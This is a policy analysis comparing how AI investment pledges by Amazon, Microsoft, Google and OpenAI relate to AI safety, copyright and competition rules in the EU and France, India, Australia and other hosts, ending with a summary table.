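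Pledges could also have influenced the Union's rules through its member states. On 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany jointly called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. France had the €109bn in pledges to protect, but it had favoured lighter rules before the pledges were made. In November 2023, 15 months before the summit, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models while the Union was still negotiating the Act. France's concern then was Mistral. Its support for the delay is therefore weak evidence that the pledges changed its position.

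France couldn't have made the change alone. A law of this kind needs approval from the European Parliament and from 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population, and France has about 15%. SoftBank's €75bn pledge came too late to have influenced the change. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council, where the governments vote, had agreed to the compromise by 13 May 2026, nearly three weeks before the pledge.

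French members of parliament have made the strongest accusation of lobbying. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), an inquiry by the lower house, has a chapter on what it calls ferocious lobbying by American technology firms, which describes the omnibus as an enormous gift to them. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* makes clear that this complaint concerns a separate proposal in the package, on personal data and its use for training AI, so it is not evidence about the AI Act's new dates.

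### What France could offer by itself

France controls planning and, through state-owned companies, much of its electricity system, and its concessions in these areas are easier to connect with the pledges. Loupia (2026) reported for the French technology site Clubic that a data centre in the most congested parts of the Paris region can wait up to nine years for power. The five fast-track sites were to have more than 700 MW each within three or four years. A deputy's written question in the Assemblée nationale also describes a recent law that lets the government class data centres as projects of major national interest, which simplifies their procedures.

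These measures resemble the British Data Centre Covenant's offer of faster connections, and they address the obstacle developers actually face. They also go mostly to foreign firms, since non-European companies account for more than 90% of the power reserved for French data centre projects, according to the inquiry's figures in *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026). *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026), an investigation by a group that monitors large companies, argues that American technology firms largely inspired the policy. The benefits are consistent with that view but don't prove it, because a government that wanted data centres for its own reasons would also have sped up connections.

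### Fines in the same months

Pledges to France do not appear to have protected companies from the Union in competition cases. On 23 April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris summit, the Commission fined Apple €500m and Meta €200m under the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for the largest platforms. It fined Google €2.95bn in September over online advertising, and in December it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120m under a separate law on online content. Microsoft had promised France €4bn in May 2024, but on 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses should also come under the Digital Markets Act. It did so the day before it proposed to delay the AI Act.

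The size of the fines could still reflect leniency. A fine under the Digital Markets Act can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and Apple's was about 0.15%. American trade pressure explains any such restraint better than investment does. The Commission fined Google in September 2025, reportedly after a delay of several days because its trade commissioner feared losing a cut in American tariffs on European cars. Nobody has reported a similar delay for the sake of a data centre.

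### India: three pledges in two months

On 14 October 2025 Google promised to spend $15bn over five years on an AI data centre hub at Visakhapatnam, in the state of Andhra Pradesh. Microsoft promised $17.5bn over four years on 9 December, after its chief executive met Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The next day Amazon promised $35bn by 2030. The three pledges total $67.5bn, but more than half of that is Amazon's, which covers all its Indian businesses, including online shopping and deliveries. In 2023 Amazon's cloud division had already promised $12.7bn by 2030, so part of the $35bn may not be new.

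None of the three companies promised to finish before 2029, so in late 2026 it is too early to say whether they have kept their pledges. When Microsoft made its pledge, its project nearest to completion was a group of data centres in Hyderabad, which it expected to open in mid-2026. These will count as realised investment once they are running, but Microsoft announced them in 2022, so they are poor evidence that anything India did in 2025 attracted the investment.

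On safety, the electronics ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, 22 days after Google's pledge. They are voluntary, and officials said India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. This approach predates the pledge. The government told Parliament in April 2023 that it wasn't planning a law on AI, and a committee preferred existing laws and voluntary commitments in its January 2025 draft. India tried something stricter once, in March 2024, when the ministry told platforms to get permission before releasing untested models. It withdrew that demand within two weeks, after start-ups protested and 19 months before Google's announcement. The score is therefore "unchanged".

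India then became stricter. In February 2026, two months after the Microsoft and Amazon pledges, it required platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and gave them three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful content after an official order. Google, which owns YouTube, is among the companies most affected. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compare national policies up to August 2026, still describe India's AI governance as "evolving".

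India also had a draft competition law, modelled partly on the Digital Markets Act, that would have imposed duties on the largest platforms before any abuse was proven. The government published it in March 2024 and had still not put it before Parliament when companies made their pledges in 2025. American trade officials disliked it, and so did some Indian start-ups that feared it would cover them. The delay began before the pledges, so they cannot have caused it, but they could have prolonged it.

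### India's tax relief is a different kind of concession

The clearest favour to the investors was a tax holiday until 2047, which the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, offered foreign cloud companies in the budget of 1 February 2026. It covers services they sell to customers abroad from data centres in India. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profits remain taxable.

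Without the holiday, India could claim that a foreign company earned part of its worldwide profit at its Indian data centre. Suppose India attributed $200m a year of profit from foreign customers to one site. At the 35% rate for foreign companies, before surcharges, the tax would be $70m a year, and under the holiday it would be nothing. If an Indian subsidiary runs the site, the budget lets it declare a profit of 15% on its costs. On costs of $500m, it would declare $75m and pay roughly $19m in tax at a rate of about 25%. India would still collect that tax but give up its claim on the foreign company's much larger business run through the site.

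India's tax holiday is an open offer of lower tax for using Indian data centres, comparable to the American tariff exemptions. Any foreign cloud company can use it, including one that never made a pledge. It doesn't relax any safety, copyright or competition rule, and counting it alongside changes that do would make India look as if it had traded away its AI rules. It is also unclear whether the holiday attracted extra investment, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all announced their plans before the budget. Either they would have invested without the holiday, or officials had told them to expect it. Correspondence between the finance ministry and the three companies in autumn 2025 would show which.

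States also compete for these projects. A minister in Karnataka, a rival of Andhra Pradesh, put the incentives Google received for Visakhapatnam at 220bn rupees (about $2.5bn), or 17% of the pledge. He had reason to choose a high estimate. Wisconsin has also used incentives to attract investment.

### Paying for training data in India

On 8 December 2025, the day before Microsoft's pledge, a committee under India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory copyright licence for AI training, which few investors had asked for. Developers would not need permission to copy works they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay royalties, set as a share of revenue, to a central body that would distribute them. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented and asked for a text and data mining exception.

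The proposal is more lenient than current Indian law but stricter than the free exception Nasscom wanted. Current law has no general exception for commercial AI training, so copyright owners can demand a licence or refuse one. Under the proposal, no single publisher could block a developer. If India tied the royalty to sales in the country, a developer couldn't avoid it by training its model in Texas, as it can avoid British copyright law.

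It is too early to score this case, because the committee's proposal isn't law. But Microsoft and Amazon announced $52.5bn of investment within two days of its publication. They had surely prepared the announcements earlier, and neither company postponed. This is modest evidence that the training rules weren't decisive for what they planned to build, much of which will run already-trained models and ordinary cloud services.

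### Australia: the same pledges, two decisions

On 14 June 2025 Amazon promised to spend A$20bn on Australian data centres from 2025 to 2029, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared with the company in Seattle. The sum covers operating and maintaining data centres as well as building them. Amazon had already promised A$13.2bn for 2023 to 2027. If it spread that sum evenly and counted the three overlapping years in both pledges, about A$7.9bn of the A$20bn, or 40%, was not new. On 4 December OpenAI and the Australian data centre company NextDC announced a memorandum of understanding for a A$7bn campus in western Sydney. Like OpenAI's British arrangement, it was an agreement to plan a project and did not bind either company to build it.

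In August 2025, between those announcements, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, published interim advice that AI developers would have welcomed. It asked for views on a text and data mining exception to copyright and recommended pausing work on mandatory safety rules. The government later rejected the exception but followed the advice on safety rules.

Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the copyright exception on 26 October. Scott Farquhar, who chairs the Tech Council of Australia, had argued for it in July, telling journalists that fixing copyright law could unlock billions of dollars of foreign investment. Authors, musicians and news publishers campaigned against the exception, and the government asked its copyright working group to look at licensing instead. OpenAI signed with NextDC 39 days after Rowland's announcement. At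 least one AI developer was therefore still willing to announce an Australian project without the exception, which suggests that p0, the chance of investment without the concession, was higher than Farquhar had implied.

The Australian government accepted the advice on safety. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, had proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and records that regulators could inspect. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 abandoned them as separate legal duties, so the outcome is scored as "dropped" against the 2024 proposal. The government would instead rely on existing laws and give A$29.9m to a new AI Safety Institute, which can test models but can't fine anyone.

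The plan listed attracting investment among its aims, so an implicit exchange is possible. OpenAI's announcement two days later makes an exchange look more likely than it is, because a company that knew the plan's date would have had good reason to wait for it whatever ministers had decided. Husic had lost his post in May 2025, a month before Amazon's pledge, and his successor was less committed to the guardrails. The change of minister and the Productivity Commission's advice are enough to explain the decision.

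The two decisions are easier to compare than most such cases because the government, the pledges, the adviser and the American trade pressure were the same, and only 37 days separated the announcements. If the pledges had been strong enough to decide AI policy, they should have produced a copyright exception too. The difference that stands out is the opposition to that exception. Creative workers and publishers knew what they would lose, while the people whom a safety rule might protect from a faulty hiring system don't know that they would benefit.

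The two decisions can be explained equally well by a government preference not to legislate on AI. Both an exception and the guardrails would have needed a bill, so a government with that preference would have refused both and left the law as it was. On this reading, the Australian government conceded nothing to either authors or investors.

Large technology firms still faced other Australian rules. On 27 October 2025, the day after Rowland's decision, the competition regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers over a price rise linked to its AI assistant. In December, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect despite opposition from American companies. But the competition rules for large platforms that the Treasury proposed in December 2024 did not lead to a bill in the following year.

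### All five hosts together

The table ranks the five hosts by the size of their pledges and scores each rule against the government's earlier stated position. The American figure is a running total of private AI pledges, while the others include only a few large announcements, so only large differences between them are meaningful. All the figures cover several years, but the percentages compare them with one year's national output.

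| Host | Main pledges | Safety | Copyright | Competition | Strongest rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2.9tn, about 10% of output | Unchanged against Trump's promise, dropped against Biden's policy | Not scored; left mainly to courts | Not scored; left mainly to courts | Trump's earlier promises and rivalry with China |
| European Union | €109bn to France, about 4% of French output | High-risk duties delayed; new bans | Unchanged | Unchanged, with fines and new cases | Late standards and lobbying by European industry |
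| India | $67.5bn, about 1.6% | Unchanged, then stricter on labelling | Undecided; compulsory payment proposed | Delayed | A preference for voluntary rules since 2023 |
| United Kingdom | £31bn, about 1% | Dropped; narrower clause proposed | Stricter than first proposed | Mixed | American pressure and access to models |
| Australia | A$27bn, about 1% | Dropped | Unchanged | Delayed | Reluctance to legislate; a change of minister |

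Among the five hosts, pledge size doesn't predict leniency. Britain and Australia, the two governments that dropped a safety law they had proposed, received the smallest pledges. This doesn't show that large pledges make governments stricter. There are ten ways to choose two hosts out of five, so chance alone would pick the two smallest one time in ten, and the two largest just as often.

Pledges don't always produce softer rules. Australia refused the copyright exception that its technology industry had linked to investment, and the European Commission fined American platforms while American companies were promising money to France. The cases show little else, because Amazon or Microsoft made pledges in all five hosts and Washington pressed the other four over their technology rules.

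The cases suggest that the type of rule matters more than the size of the pledge. Three of the five hosts dropped or delayed safety rules they had proposed. Three governments outside the United States had settled their position on copyright, and none of them ended up with a softer law. The same companies made pledges throughout, so the pledges can't explain that difference, but organised opposition from authors and publishers can.

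The table has no rich country without pledges. Even New Zealand, whose government chose a light-touch AI strategy in July 2025, has a pledge from Amazon. South Korea would nevertheless be a useful addition. Amazon and OpenAI announced large projects there in October 2025, and its comprehensive AI law still took effect in January 2026, although the government put off fines for at least a year.
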